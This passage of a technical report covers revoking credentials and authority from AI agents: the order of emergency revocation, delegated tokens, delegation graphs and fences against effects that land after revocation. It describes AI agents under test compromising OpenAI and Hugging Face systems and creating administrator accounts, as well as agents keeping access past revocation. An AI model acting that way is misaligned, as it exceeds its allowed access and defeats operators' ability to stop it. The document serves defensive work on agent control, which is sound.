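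3. Switch over one program at a time and confirm that its requests succeed with the new key.
4. Watch the old key until no continuing program uses it, for at least as long as the longest interval between their regular tasks.
5. Disable the old key if the provider allows it, so that the shop can restore it if something breaks. Otherwise revoke it at a time when staff can deal with failures.
6. Delete the old key and its remaining copies.

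Giving all the remaining programs one new shared key would be quicker, but the next retirement would have the same problem. In IT Brew's article, Shanti Greene of AnswerRocket, an AI software company, recommends a unique key for each agent for a different reason. If an agent gets stuck in a loop and runs up charges, the key shows which agent it is.

The old key works throughout steps 1 to 4, which is acceptable only if the operator has no reason to think an intruder has a copy. If theft is suspected, the shop should revoke the key at once and accept that the description program will stop until it has a new one. The operator can shorten that outage by creating the replacement key in advance.

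### The order of revocation in an emergency

In an emergency, the operator first has to prevent the agent, or anyone else with its credentials, from gaining more access, even if this stops other programs.

1. Stop new issuance. The operator disables the agent's client at the authorisation server and removes its permission to assume roles or create keys and accounts. Otherwise the agent could replace each credential as fast as the operator revokes it.
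2. Revoke refresh tokens and static keys. They last longest, and a refresh token can produce more access tokens if the first step missed a server or has not yet taken effect.
3. End sessions. The operator revokes access tokens and cloud sessions, which by now nobody should be able to renew.
4. Disable the service identity. This can block credentials that are missing from the list, because services that check the account will refuse anything that depends on it. Disabling it also keeps the account available for investigators.
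5. Stop scheduled work. A job that signs in under another identity is unaffected by the first four steps, so the operator has to disable it separately.
6. Replace signing keys, but only if the earlier steps cannot end the access soon enough or someone may have copied a signing key.

The operator should do a step earlier if circumstances require it. If nothing else uses the agent's identity, the operator can disable it as part of the first step. The nightly refund job can wait a few minutes because it is not due until 02:00, but the operator should deal with a job due at 12:07 first.

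Lu (2026), in *Safe AI Evaluation*, a paper on testing AI agents, deals with scheduled work earlier. In Lu's "coordinated shutdown", a controller uses protected records of everything the agent started or delegated to cancel running and pending tasks, disable schedules and revoke access. An independent check follows, which Lu says should not delay an urgent stop. Lu also notes that stopping an agent can trigger new work, because another program may start a task when the agent's regular signal stops. The operator has to disable that task before stopping the agent. This order depends on reliable records, and Lu acknowledges that incomplete ones make it harder to stop only the affected work. An operator without such records has more reason to stop issuing credentials first, which doesn't require finding every task.

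Investigators may later need to know which tokens existed and when each was last used. *AI Agents Are the New Privileged Accounts* (Tech Jacks Solutions, 2026), a machine-generated security briefing and so a weak source, advises exporting this information before revoking anything because it may disappear afterwards. If the export takes only seconds, it is worth doing first. If it takes longer, the operator can stop issuing new tokens, export the list, and then revoke the existing ones.

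### Revoking access tokens too early

Suppose the operator skips the first step and starts by revoking the refund agent's access token. A leftover worker program still has a copy of the refresh token.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:05 | The operator revokes the access token that expires at 12:40. |
| 12:09 | The worker uses the refresh token to obtain a new access token that lasts for 60 minutes. |
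| 12:10 | The operator revokes the refresh token and finishes the list. |
| 13:10 | The records service stops accepting the new access token, after one minute of clock tolerance. |

An operator can revoke every token on its list and still leave a worker with access for another hour, if the worker used its refresh token to get a new access token after the operator made the list. Checking tokens with the issuer may not help, because the issuer would correctly report the new token as active. Some authorisation servers would cancel the new token when the operator revokes the refresh token, but not all.

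In the correct order, the operator first blocks the client and revokes the refresh token at 12:05. With the one-minute propagation delay used earlier, the authorisation server could issue the last access token at 12:06. The operator then asks the server to cancel every access token from the grant, including any issued during that minute. If the records service caches token statuses for five minutes, access ends by 12:12. If it checks tokens locally, the last token could work until 13:07, as in the earlier timeline.

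### Replacing signing keys

When an authorisation server signs tokens with a private key, services check the signatures with the matching public key. Anyone with a copy of the private key can create tokens that these services will accept. Revoking known tokens doesn't fix this, because someone with the key can make more. The issuer has to create a new signing key, and every service has to stop trusting the old one.

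Routine key rotation usually leaves the old key trusted for a while, so tokens that depend on it can keep working. In an emergency, the issuer has to remove the old key immediately, which invalidates the tokens of every customer and program that relied on it. They all have to obtain new ones, possibly at the same time.

The change also takes time to reach services that keep a copy of the public keys. If the issuer removes the old key at 12:10 and the customer-records service refreshes its copy once an hour, the service might accept the old key until 13:10. The refund agent's original token would have stopped working at 12:41 anyway, so replacing the key would disrupt everyone else and might not end this token's access any sooner, unless the operator also forced the service to refresh its copy.

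The shop can't replace the keys that Amazon or Google uses to sign credentials. If another company runs the records system, that company would have to replace that system's signing keys.

### The Salesloft Drift tokens in 2025

Drift is a marketing chat agent from the software company Salesloft. Customers connect it to services such as Salesforce, which stores sales and customer records, and Google Workspace. In August 2025, intruders used OAuth tokens stolen from these connections to reach more than 700 organisations, according to *AI Security* (Kolhe, 2026), a Cloud Security Alliance post by an Okta employee. An August 2025 post by Google's Threat Intelligence Group gives the date the tokens were revoked, which Kolhe does not.

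- Between March and June, the intruders gained access to Salesloft's GitHub account. They later reached Drift's cloud environment and took customers' tokens, many of which were months old.
- From 8 August until at least 18 August, they used the tokens to copy data from customers' Salesforce accounts.
- On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens for Salesforce.
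- On 28 August, Google warned that the theft extended beyond Salesforce and advised customers to treat every token connected to Drift as compromised.

Twelve days passed between the first known use and the revocation, so the minutes that a revocation takes to spread hardly matter here. Kolhe writes that the activity looked legitimate because the tokens were valid and the services trusted them, so nobody had an obvious reason to revoke them sooner. The warning on 28 August also shows why a list has to cover every issuer, since revoking Drift's access to Salesforce did not cancel its tokens for other services.

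It also did not cancel the API keys the intruders found in the stolen data. Each key had its own issuer, and its owner had to find and revoke it separately.

Kolhe presents the theft as a case of permission lasting longer than it was needed. The evidence for this is incomplete, because Kolhe does not say how many of the 700 organisations had stopped using Drift. A proper retirement procedure would have protected those that had. The others were still using the connection, so they would have needed narrower permissions, faster detection or tokens that a thief could not use without a separate key.

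### OpenAI and Hugging Face in July 2026

During testing by OpenAI in July 2026, AI agents compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describe the following actions on credentials. Times are in UTC.

| Date | Action |
|---|---|
| 5 July | OpenAI took a compromised internal software service offline and revoked agents' credentials. |
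| 5–6 July | OpenAI stopped giving new research workloads a credential that many agents had shared. |
| By 16 July | Hugging Face had revoked and replaced the affected credentials and tokens, and had begun replacing others as a precaution. It advised users to replace their own access tokens. |
| 20 July | In the first hours of the day, OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created. |
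| 20 July | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about credentials found in its investigation. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them. |

OpenAI's chronology also records that an agent created an administrator account at 16:48 on 19 July and staff deleted it about eight hours later, at 00:55. A credential list made during the first response on 5 July could not have included this account, so an operator has to make a new list when unexplained activity continues after a revocation.

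Withdrawing the shared credential from new workloads keeps more agents from receiving it but does not revoke it, so a copy that an existing agent has saved works until the issuer rejects it. In its description of the steps taken on 5 and 6 July, OpenAI does not specify whether the revocation covered the shared credential.

Hugging Face's notice gives no dates or numbers for its revocations, and neither company reports how long revoked credentials kept working. OpenAI's account of its initial response does not mention replacing signing keys, but it does mention a full rebuild of the compromised cluster, its database and its storage, which may have included new keys.

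### Official guidance on stopping and decommissioning

The EU's AI Act has rules on stopping AI systems but does not explicitly require operators to revoke the systems' credentials. Article 14, on human oversight of high-risk systems, requires that the people in charge be able to bring a system to a halt in a safe state, using a "stop" button or similar procedure. Article 20 requires providers of high-risk systems that break the Act's rules to correct, withdraw, disable or recall them. A regulator could argue that a system is not in a safe state while its scheduled jobs continue to pay refunds, but the Act does not state this.

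Article 14 contains no general requirement for organisations to prove that every AI-driven action was authorised when it occurred, though Kolhe claims that it would impose one from August 2026. That date is also outdated, because the EU has since postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

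The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. It calls for procedures to decommission AI systems safely and mechanisms to deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways, but neither provision mentions credentials. NIST may issue more specific advice, since it has said it will use the results of a workshop on AI incidents to inform future guidelines. Lu also cites joint guidance from NIST and two US security agencies, the NSA and CISA, on preparing for incidents while training and evaluating AI systems.

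NIST's catalogue of security controls, which is not specific to AI, comes closer to a rule on credentials. Its control AC-2 covers disabling accounts that an organisation no longer needs, and calls for a process to change a shared account's credentials when someone leaves the group that uses it. Applied to agents, AC-2 would cover the refund agent's service identity and, by analogy, a password or key that it shared with other programs. An organisation that reviews only its list of accounts could overlook an API key that identifies only a project, because the key has no account of its own.

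## Credentials passed on to sub-agents and other services

The sub-agent's token for customer records may have kept working after the operator revoked the refund agent's tokens at 12:05. The refund agent had obtained that token from the authorisation server for the sub-agent to use, and the server may treat it as a separate credential. A narrow token is safer than a copy of the refund agent's own, because the sub-agent can do less damage with it. But the operator then has more tokens to find, and other companies may have issued some of them.

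### How an agent obtains a token for a sub-agent

The standard method is token exchange, which Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, define as follows:

1. The agent sends its current token to the authorisation server. It may also name the service it wants to reach, the permissions it wants and the party that will act.
2. The server validates what it has received and applies its own policy, which may lead it to refuse.
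3. The server returns a new token, often with fewer permissions or a shorter lifetime.
4. The agent or sub-agent presents the new token to the service.

A service can make the same exchange. In the standard's example, a service receives a token with a request and trades it for one that works on a backend system for one minute. Services can therefore use an agent's token to obtain others that the agent never sees.

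The new token may name both the user and the agent acting for that user, or only the user. If it names only the user, an operator who searches for tokens by agent will miss it unless the server keeps a separate record.

According to Jones and colleagues, exchanging one token for another creates no "tight linkage" between the two. Some servers may cancel the new token when someone revokes the original, but the standard does not make this a general feature. The server can even issue a refresh token to a client that needs access after the original credential stops being valid. Under the revocation standard by Lodderstedt and colleagues, revoking the refund agent's refresh token may also cancel the sub-agent's token, but only if the server counts both as part of the same grant. A sub-agent could also keep exchanging its token for a fresh one shortly before each expiry, unless the server's policy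 prevents it.

Some newer token formats, such as Biscuits and Macaroons, let the holder add restrictions to a token and pass it on without contacting the issuer. This avoids a network request, but the issuer has no record of the restricted tokens. South describes revocation along a chain of these handoffs as largely unsolved.

### Tokens issued by another company

Suppose the sub-agent also arranges returns with a courier company, which accepts the records system's tokens as evidence of the shop's approval.

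| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:50 | The refund agent obtains a 60-minute token for the sub-agent. |
| 11:55 | The courier's authorisation server accepts that token and issues one of its own, valid for eight hours. |
| 12:05 | The operator revokes the refund agent's tokens at the records system. |
| 12:51 | The sub-agent's records token stops working, after one minute of clock tolerance, if the server did not cancel it earlier. |
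| 19:55 | The courier's token expires. |

The operator cannot cancel the courier's token at the records system, because the courier issued it. The courier's server accepts an ordinary revocation request only from the sub-agent, the client that holds the token. If the sub-agent is out of control, the shop has to ask the courier to cancel the token.

South points to two standards that could automate this request. The Shared Signals Framework lets organisations notify each other of security events, including revocations, in near real time. OpenID Provider Commands lets an identity provider tell a service to end an account's access. Neither helps unless the courier supports it and acts on the message.

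A delay in notifying the courier could also cost the shop money. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), which cites an English case from 1879, a business that has presented an agent as authorised can remain bound under common law by the agent's dealings with someone who acts in good faith and does not know of the revocation. The shop might therefore have to pay for a collection that the sub-agent booked at 14:00. The rule comes from cases about human agents, and courts may not apply it to AI agents in the same way. The paper proposes a system that automatically invalidates every derived credential and records when each company received the notice, so that contracts can settle who bears losses that arise between revocation and notice.

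### Which agents should lose access

An agent may have received authority from more than one source, which complicates cancelling everything that came from a withdrawn delegation. A directed graph can represent these sources, with each agent as a point and an arrow from one agent to another wherever the first has delegated authority to the second. The user is the root, where all authority begins.

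Call the graph *G*, and let reach(*G*) be the set of agents that someone can reach from the root by following arrows. If *e* is the delegation to be withdrawn, then *G* \ {*e*} is the graph without it. Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, define the agents that should lose access as

**reach(*G*) \ reach(*G* \ {*e*})**

Withdrawing *e* removes authority from the agents that were reachable from the root only through *e*. An agent with even one path that avoids *e* keeps its authority.

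Suppose the shop expands its refund system. The user authorises the refund agent, A. A authorises an order-checking agent, B, and a fraud-checking agent, C. B authorises D, which looks up customers, and E, which books couriers. C also authorises D. The shop then decides to withdraw A's delegation to B.

1. Before the withdrawal, the reachable agents are A, B, C, D and E.
2. Without the arrow from A to B, they are A, C and D.
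3. The difference is B and E, so these two should lose access.

A cascade down the tree would cut off B and everything below it, including D. C's fraud checks would then fail, although nobody had withdrawn C's authority or its delegation to D.

D keeps its authority, but any token it received through B must still be revoked. Otherwise D could keep using the authority that the shop withdrew from B, which Zhu and Wang call laundering authority through a shared agent. If D needs a token for its remaining work, the revoked one must be replaced with one based on C's grant. Zhu and Wang also require proof that continuing work has moved to another valid source of authority.

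The replacement should carry only the permissions C can give. If B let D see payment details and C let D see only addresses, D must lose access to payment details. The operator therefore needs a separate graph for each permission. In the graph for payment details, D's only path runs through B, so the formula correctly includes D among the agents that lose access.

A new token should not reset a spending limit. If D has already paid £300 of a shared £500 refund allowance, at most £200 should remain when it gets a new token. Shared limits also need to be checked against the agents' combined spending. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a task with permission to buy one item, where checking each agent separately can let them buy more than one in total.

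The formula also applies only when one valid path is enough. If the shop required approval from both B and C before D could act, withdrawing A's delegation to B should stop D as well. If the shop withdrew the user's delegation to A, all five agents would lose access under either method, because every path begins with that delegation.

### Why a list of current permissions is not enough

An operator needs to know who authorised each agent, as well as which agents have access now. *ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an organisation that authorises a manager agent, which then authorises another agent to export data. In a second version, the organisation has also authorised the export agent directly. The agents have the same access in both versions, but if the organisation withdraws the manager's authority, the export should continue only in the second version.

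The number of such hidden differences grows quickly. Choi and colleagues arrange *N* agents in a chain, so each can already reach every later one. There are then *N*(*N* − 1)/2 possible direct grants that skip ahead in the chain, counting those from the root. Adding any of them changes nobody's current access, but each could determine whether an agent keeps its access after some later revocation. Since each grant may be present or absent, at least 2^(*N*(*N* − 1)/2) different histories, or 1,024 for five agents, lead to the same current access.

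Storing the necessary information still takes little space. In their model, *N*² bits per permission are enough for *N* agents, which is just over a kilobyte for 100 agents. Recording every grant when an agent makes it is harder, especially across companies.

Language models are unreliable at making allow-or-deny decisions from a summary of events. Choi and colleagues tested four open-weight models on 16 pairs of cases that required opposite decisions. Given only a short extract of events, each model answered both cases correctly in at most 2 pairs. Given a trusted "allow" or "deny" decision for each case as well, each got 15 or 16 pairs right. The extracts were limited to 256 tokens, so the poor results may reflect missing facts more than weak reasoning, and the models needed to do little more than follow the supplied decision to get the good results. The findings still support having ordinary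 software make the decision from a complete record.

That software also needs a rule for what happens to an agent's grants when the agent loses its own authority. If the software keeps B's grant to E, E regains access as soon as someone authorises B again. If it deletes the grant, B has to authorise E again. Deletion is safer when the shop restores B after an incident, because B's old sub-agents do not regain access unnoticed.

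### VERA's contract and experiments

VERA, short for Verifiable Edge Revocation for Agents, applies the formula to agents run by different companies. An "edge" is one arrow in the graph. Liu and colleagues set out what the software around the agents has to provide:

- The company running the delegating agent signs each delegation, which has its own identifier.
- The company running the receiving agent signs a complete list of the delegations that agent has accepted.
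- A revocation names one or more delegations, and the delegating company signs it.
- The accompanying proof lists the agents that lose access and gives a valid path for every agent that keeps it. A signed roster prevents anyone from leaving an agent out of both groups.

Another company can check this proof without contacting a central service. The signed list of accepted delegations prevents anyone from hiding C's delegation to D and using the omission to falsely prove that D has lost its only source of authority.

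VERA also handles several withdrawals at once. Software that calculates the effect of each withdrawal separately can miss agents that should lose access. In the shop's graph, withdrawing A's delegation to B cuts off B and E, while withdrawing its delegation to C cuts off only C. Combining those results wrongly leaves D with access, because each calculation leaves D's other path in place. Liu and colleagues tested 39,991 sets of withdrawals on randomly generated graphs and found that combining separate results missed at least one agent in about 21% of cases. Software can avoid the error by removing all the withdrawn delegations before calculating, or by updating the graph after each withdrawal.

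The main experiment used LangGraph, a framework for building agent workflows. The researchers ran 25 combinations of workflow and input 20 times each, which produced 500 traces and 2,000 signed delegations. In 13 of the 25 combinations, at least one agent had received authority from several other agents. The researchers then simulated 1,960 withdrawals, each of a single delegation.

VERA identified the right agents in every case. A tree cascade did so in 35.7% of cases, and a cascade limited to one company's agents did so in 49.0%. The limited cascade missed agents in all 880 cases where the loss of authority crossed a company boundary. In 320 cases where a shared agent had another source of authority, VERA preserved the agent's access, while the tree cascade removed it. VERA also rejected all 500 revocations from unauthorised signers and all 260 attempts to hide a delegation.

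VERA's formula also defined the right answers, so its perfect score on the withdrawals is less impressive than it looks. The other methods' error rates are more informative, but they depend on how often agents share sub-agents in the workflows the researchers chose. The 20 repetitions tested whether the software was stable and did not add new kinds of workflow.

The limited evidence from existing software points the same way. The researchers extracted 47 graphs from 28 open-source LangGraph applications, and 31 of them contained an agent with several parents. The test required graphs without loops, and only 18 qualified. On those, a tree cascade gave the wrong answer for 54.9% of the arrows. The graphs came from program code, so they show possible handovers between agents, not actual revocations.

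Speed is unlikely to be an obstacle. For 2,000 agents, calculating who loses access took about 2 milliseconds, and checking the proof took 464 milliseconds, most of it spent verifying signatures. A company runs these steps when a revocation arrives, not on every request.

But VERA does not deliver the revocation. If the courier never receives it, the courier's service will keep accepting the old authority. VERA also cannot resolve contradictory records signed by the same company. Its result is a list of agents, so the operator still has to replace D's token from B separately.

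### Other ways to revoke delegated access

A token can instead contain a reference to its parent, the token it came from. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (Subramanian and Sengupta, 2026) describes a service that follows these references and rejects a request if any token in the chain has been revoked. In the paper's example, a user can stop a group of travel-booking agents by revoking the first grant.

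This works well in the shop's case because revoking B's token from A invalidates E's token and the one D received through B, while D's token from C still passes the check. The operator doesn't have to calculate who loses access or search for D's old token. However, the checks add a delay that grows with the length of the chain. If each status check took 20 milliseconds, the three tokens from A to B to D would add 60 milliseconds to a request. Every issuer in the chain also has to be reachable, and storing the answers to save time would reintroduce a period when revoked tokens still work. Subramanian and Sengupta do not report measured delays.

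Revoking credentials by agent identifier would be simpler for the operator. *OAuth 2.0 Agent Authorization Explicit Revocation* (Chen and Su, 2026) proposes a request that names an agent, a reason and a "cascade depth". A depth of 0 limits the revocation to that agent, and −1 extends it to all its sub-agents. The reply would list the affected agents, the number of tokens revoked and any failures, whereas the current revocation standard returns only a success code.

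Neither setting produces the right result for the shop. Revoking B with depth 0 leaves E's token working. Unlimited depth would presumably cut off D as well, because the draft has no exception for an agent with another source of authority. The operator could revoke B and E in separate requests, but would first have to identify them as the right agents, and D's token from B would remain.

The proposal is an Internet-Draft, a working document at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. It is an individual submission that no IETF working group has adopted. The only version found is dated 27 April 2026 and expired on 29 October. Its security section reads "TBD". The abstract mentions coordination protocols, but the draft does not explain how a revocation would reach another company's server.

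Operators can also let delegated tokens expire. This needs no graph if the server never lets a new token outlast its parent. The sub-agent's token from 11:50 would then have expired at 12:40, along with the refund agent's. When tokens can be renewed, it is harder to predict when access will end. Subramanian and Sengupta suggest a lifetime of about five minutes. With that lifetime, 2,000 agents would make at least 24,000 renewal requests an hour. The server must also refuse to renew E's token once B has lost its authority, so it needs a record of where E's authority came from. In their draft *Chain Delegation for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) propose recording each delegation inside the token, which could supply that information.

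| Method | Result when A withdraws its delegation to B | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| VERA | B and E lose access | Signed records from every company |
| Tree cascade | B, D and E lose access | Interrupts C's work with D |
| Parent-linked tokens | Tokens obtained through B stop working, and D's token from C still works | A slower check for longer chains |
| Chen and Su, depth 0 | Only B loses access | Leaves E's token working |
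| Chen and Su, unlimited depth | B, E and probably D lose access | Interrupts C's work with D |
| Expiry alone | Access ends as tokens expire, unless agents can renew them | A delay, and frequent renewals if lifetimes are short |

### When to cut off more than necessary

Suppose an intruder has taken control of B. The graph shows that D still has permission through C, but not whether D is safe. B may have sent D malicious instructions, or the intruder may have copied D's other token. The graph may also be missing a delegation that B made during the attack. Liu and colleagues accept that after someone steals a key, it can be appropriate to revoke all of an agent's authority, or even all of a company's agents.

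The draft *Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026) would let a security tool ask an authorisation server to revoke all of a user's tokens and make the user sign in again. The operator would not need to know which agent held which token, but tokens issued by other companies' servers could still work.

Cutting off D makes sense if the expected harm from leaving it running exceeds the cost of stopping it. If there is a 5% chance that the intruder controls D, and D could pay out £10,000 before staff finish checking it, the expected loss is £500, so stopping D would be worthwhile if the interruption cost £200. The shop would have to guess these figures, but an interruption is usually easier to reverse than a payment.

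Broad revocation can also do harm. If D also blocks suspicious payments, stopping it could help the intruder. Frequent unnecessary outages may make staff reluctant to revoke credentials, and GitGuardian already gives that reluctance as a reason exposed credentials stay active. In VERA's LangGraph tests, a tree cascade cut off agents unnecessarily for an average of 47% of the delegations in each workflow.

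For a routine change, such as replacing B with a better order-checking agent, the shop has time to calculate the exact result and should leave D running. After a suspected theft, it can stop B, D and E at once and use the graph to decide what to restore. Staff would check D before restarting it with a new token based on C's grant.

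## Jobs and requests authorised before revocation

If an operator stops a refund agent after it has approved refunds, the nightly job will still pay them at 02:00. This happens even if the operator has revoked all the agent's credentials by then, because the job signs in under its own service identity and no system rechecks whether the agent's approvals are still valid.

Revoking a credential changes only the results of later permission checks, so it does not stop work that has already passed its last check, such as a request that a server is still processing, a queued message, a scheduled job or a callback (code that runs when a message or result arrives). This work can still take effect after the revocation window has closed and every service rejects the old credential.

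### From permission to payment

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *When Does Authorization End?*, follows authority through five stages, which he writes as *g → a → c → F → e*. One of the agent's refunds passes through them like this:

| Stage | Meaning | In the shop |
|---|---|---|
| *g*, the grant | A standing permission | The refund agent may approve refunds |
| *a*, the authorisation | One use of the grant | At 11:50 the agent approves £40 for a customer |
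| *c*, the carrier | Whatever takes the authorisation onward | The entry in the list of approved refunds, and the job that reads the list at 02:00 |
| *F*, the commit point | The last moment at which anyone can still prevent the effect | The payment service sends the payment |
| *e*, the effect | The change in the outside world | The customer receives £40 |

The shop's software checks the agent's permission only once, at 11:50. The operator revokes the grant at 12:05, 15 minutes after the check and almost 14 hours before the commit point. The shop could recover the money the next day, but Santos-Grueiro counts a later reversal as a separate event, so a forbidden payment remains a violation even if someone undoes it.

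When the effect happens at another company, the shop may lose control of it beforehand. *AID-Guard* (Tong, Dai and Guo, 2026) describes a system that records each request as submitted before the provider carries it out. A revocation made before this record blocks the request, but a later one blocks only future requests. If the provider's reply is lost, the operator has to find out what happened before sending a replacement, because the provider may already have made the payment. A revocation can fall between the permission check and the effect unless both belong to a single database transaction.

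### Three meanings of "access has ended"

An operator who reports that the refund agent's authority has ended could mean any of three things, which Santos-Grueiro separates:

- **Future-use closure:** nobody can use the grant again.
- **Effect closure:** nothing authorised earlier can still cause an effect that the application's rules forbid.
- **Quiescence:** the work that carries the earlier authorisation has stopped, so it can't cause any effect, allowed or forbidden.

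Future-use closure does not imply effect closure. For example, the refund agent can't approve anything after 12:05, but the £40 refund it approved earlier is still on the list, and the job will pay it.

Effect closure does not imply quiescence either. Suppose staff check the £40 refund in the afternoon and find that the customer is owed the money. If the payment service will accept that refund only for £40 and only to that customer's card, the job can safely run at 02:00, because the effect that the old authorisation still produces is not a forbidden one.

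An agent may have permission to merge one reviewed version of some code into a project on GitHub. GitHub's interface lets the agent specify that version in its request, and GitHub rejects the merge if the code has changed. The request can therefore keep running after the permission check without merging anything else. Santos-Grueiro tested this with 25 pairs of requests. GitHub merged the changed code every time when the requests didn't specify a version. When they did, it rejected all 25 changed versions and merged all 25 unchanged ones.

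The version of GitHub's MCP server that he tested does not offer this condition to agents. Reading the code again just before merging doesn't solve the problem, because the code can still change between that read and the merge. In his audit of 20 operations across different services, the developers' libraries preserved the relevant control in all 20, but the tools built for agents preserved it in only 11. The tools omitted it in two, weakened it in two and moved it to a different decision point in five.

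Whether effect closure holds depends on what the shop forbids. If the shop is retiring the agent on schedule, it may want to honour every refund approved before noon, so the waiting list is harmless. If it stopped the agent for approving false claims, it should forbid every refund that staff have not reviewed, and the same list can still lead to a forbidden payment.

Santos-Grueiro treats a grant's authority as ended once the grant has both future-use closure and effect closure for everything authorised under it. This doesn't require all work to stop, so a job that also pays refunds approved by staff can keep paying them.

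### Tests on Kubernetes and NATS

Santos-Grueiro used the same procedure on several systems:

1. Let some work pass its permission check, then hold it.
2. Remove the permission or change the system's state.
3. Wait for the system's usual sign that the change is complete.
4. Release the held work and see whether it takes effect.

He then added a repair and repeated the test, along with authorised work that was supposed to succeed.

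In Kubernetes, the held work was a request to create a ConfigMap, a small configuration record. Kubernetes checked the requester's permission and passed the request to an admission hook, software that can inspect a request before Kubernetes stores the result. While the hook held the request, Santos-Grueiro deleted the only rule that granted the permission. Kubernetes then rejected a new request from the same account, which showed that the revocation had worked, but it still stored the record from the old request in all 30 trials.

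The repair checked the permission again inside the hook. Kubernetes then stored none of the 30 forbidden records and all 30 authorised ones. The new check and the storage are still separate steps, so a revocation between them could come too late to stop a record from being stored.

NATS passes messages between programs, and its operators can purge a stream to delete the messages stored in it. Santos-Grueiro purged a stream after NATS had already delivered a message to an application. NATS then correctly reported no messages stored, waiting for delivery or awaiting acknowledgement, since its counters cover only what is inside NATS. But the application's callback still held a copy of the message, and when Santos-Grueiro released the callback, it published a new record in all 30 trials.

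His repair tracked each callback and reported the purge as complete only after the callback had finished. In all 30 trials, the authorised work finished and no forbidden record appeared after that report. The NATS maintainers told him that purging and callbacks are intentionally separate, so an application that needs the stronger guarantee has to add the tracking itself.

| System | Work held after its check | Late effects before the repair | Late effects after the repair | Authorised work that finished |
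|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kubernetes | Request to create a record | 30 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| NATS | Callback with a delivered message | 30 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Kafka | Request to write a record | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

"Late" in this table means after the system reported success. The NATS repair delays that report until the callback finishes, so the operator no longer receives a false assurance. It does not recall the message, so the effect may still happen while the operator waits.

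The failure rates of 100% don't measure how often this happens in ordinary use, because Santos-Grueiro held the work until the permission or the message had gone. He also chose the systems for their variety and wrote both the models and the tests himself. Each result covers only the path he modelled. The Kubernetes result, for instance, applies to one account, one permission rule, one type of record and one route through the server. A request that reached storage by another route could still succeed.

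### How the Kafka fence works

Kafka stores streams of records on servers called brokers. Each broker checks write permission against its own copy of the access rules, which can lag behind the central copy. In the ten unrepaired trials, after Kafka had reported that a rule was deleted, a broker that had not yet applied the deletion accepted the write request and stored the record.

Santos-Grueiro tried the obvious repair, which is to wait until every broker has applied the deletion. This achieved future-use closure, because no broker would authorise another request under the old rule. But when he paused a request that a broker had already authorised, waited for all the brokers to update and then released it, Kafka still wrote the record. His original analysis was right about the brokers, but it only went as far as the permission check. The commit point comes later, when the broker appends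 the record to its log.

A fence is a check at the commit point that rejects work done under retired authority. Santos-Grueiro's Effect Fence combines such a check with a wait for requests already on their way. It uses an epoch, a counter that only increases, to separate requests authorised before a revocation from those authorised after it.

1. When a broker authorises a write, it notes the current epoch and opens a lease, a record that this request is in progress.
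2. Before appending the record, the broker checks that the request's epoch is still current. The lease stays open until the append is finished.
3. A revocation closes the epoch. The broker opens no more leases under it.
4. The fence waits for the remaining leases from that epoch to end.
5. It also waits for every broker to confirm that it has applied the deletion since it last started.
6. Only then does it report that the revocation is complete.

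The report therefore comes at

the later of *t*<sub>rules</sub> and *t*<sub>leases</sub>

where *t*<sub>rules</sub> is when the last broker confirms the deletion and *t*<sub>leases</sub> is when the last old lease ends. A request that never finishes would delay the report indefinitely. This is inconvenient, but it is safer than telling the operator that the access has ended when it has not.

Santos-Grueiro removed parts of the design to see which were necessary. Closing the epoch without waiting for old requests left a path to a forbidden write in all eight runs. So did waiting once for old requests while still admitting new ones. Stopping all writes on the broker closed the path but also blocked unrelated programs. When he held an old request open for at least 1.5 seconds, unrelated writes finished during that time in all four runs with Effect Fence and in none with the version that stopped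 all writes.

He measured the overhead in 12 matched runs at each of two loads, 32 and 128 programs writing at once. The figures are median changes from unmodified Kafka. Slowest-write time is the time within which 99% of writes finish (the 99th percentile).

| Measure | 32 programs | 128 programs |
|---|---|---|
| Records written per second | 18.9% fewer | 15.0% fewer |
| Slowest-write time | 89.1 ms longer | 2.3 ms longer |

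The runs varied so much that these medians are only a rough guide. At the higher load, the change in records per second ranged from a 42.4% loss to a 23.4% gain. Santos-Grueiro did not control what else the host machine was doing. He suggests that batching might reduce the overhead but has not tested it.

Once the brokers' confirmations were up to date, the fence reported success a median of 18.6 milliseconds after Kafka finished the deletion, and within 50 milliseconds in all ten trials. After a broker restarted with a fresh copy of the rules, the median wait was 5.26 seconds. Both waits were much shorter than the 16 minutes that a deleted Google key typically kept working in Leon's tests.

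The guarantee covers only ordinary writes by one account to one topic (a named stream of records), with a fixed set of brokers. It excludes transactions, other credentials that might permit the same write, and most changes to the set of brokers. The fence is a 644-line prototype attached to Kafka from outside, so a company could not simply switch it on.

### Cancelling the work instead

An operator might try to stop jobs authorised before revocation by cancelling them as well as revoking the agent's credentials. But cancellation in MCP and A2A is only a request, and in MCP it may also take time to spread. Zhu and Wang consider this unavoidable for remote work, some of which may already have passed a point of no return.

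Their tests also show that cutting off authority at its source is not enough. In one run, the test system retired the original authority but had no fence where the effect occurred, and it accepted an effect that the agent had scheduled earlier. In two runs that also had the fence, it rejected the same kind of effect. The fence also worked in one run with a restart and another with a leftover process. These are only a few constructed cases, but they agree with what Santos-Grueiro found in Kafka.

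Cancellation can fail even inside a single program. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested six frameworks, which are software libraries for building agents. Each test was a small program without a language model. In the cancellation test, the program cancelled a run while a tool was running, then recorded whether the tool still took effect after the framework had confirmed the cancellation. The timeout test did the same with a deadline instead.

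| Framework | After cancellation | After a timeout |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Effect still happened | Effect still happened |
| LangGraph.js | Effect still happened | Effect still happened |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Effect still happened | No late effect |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Effect still happened | Effect still happened |
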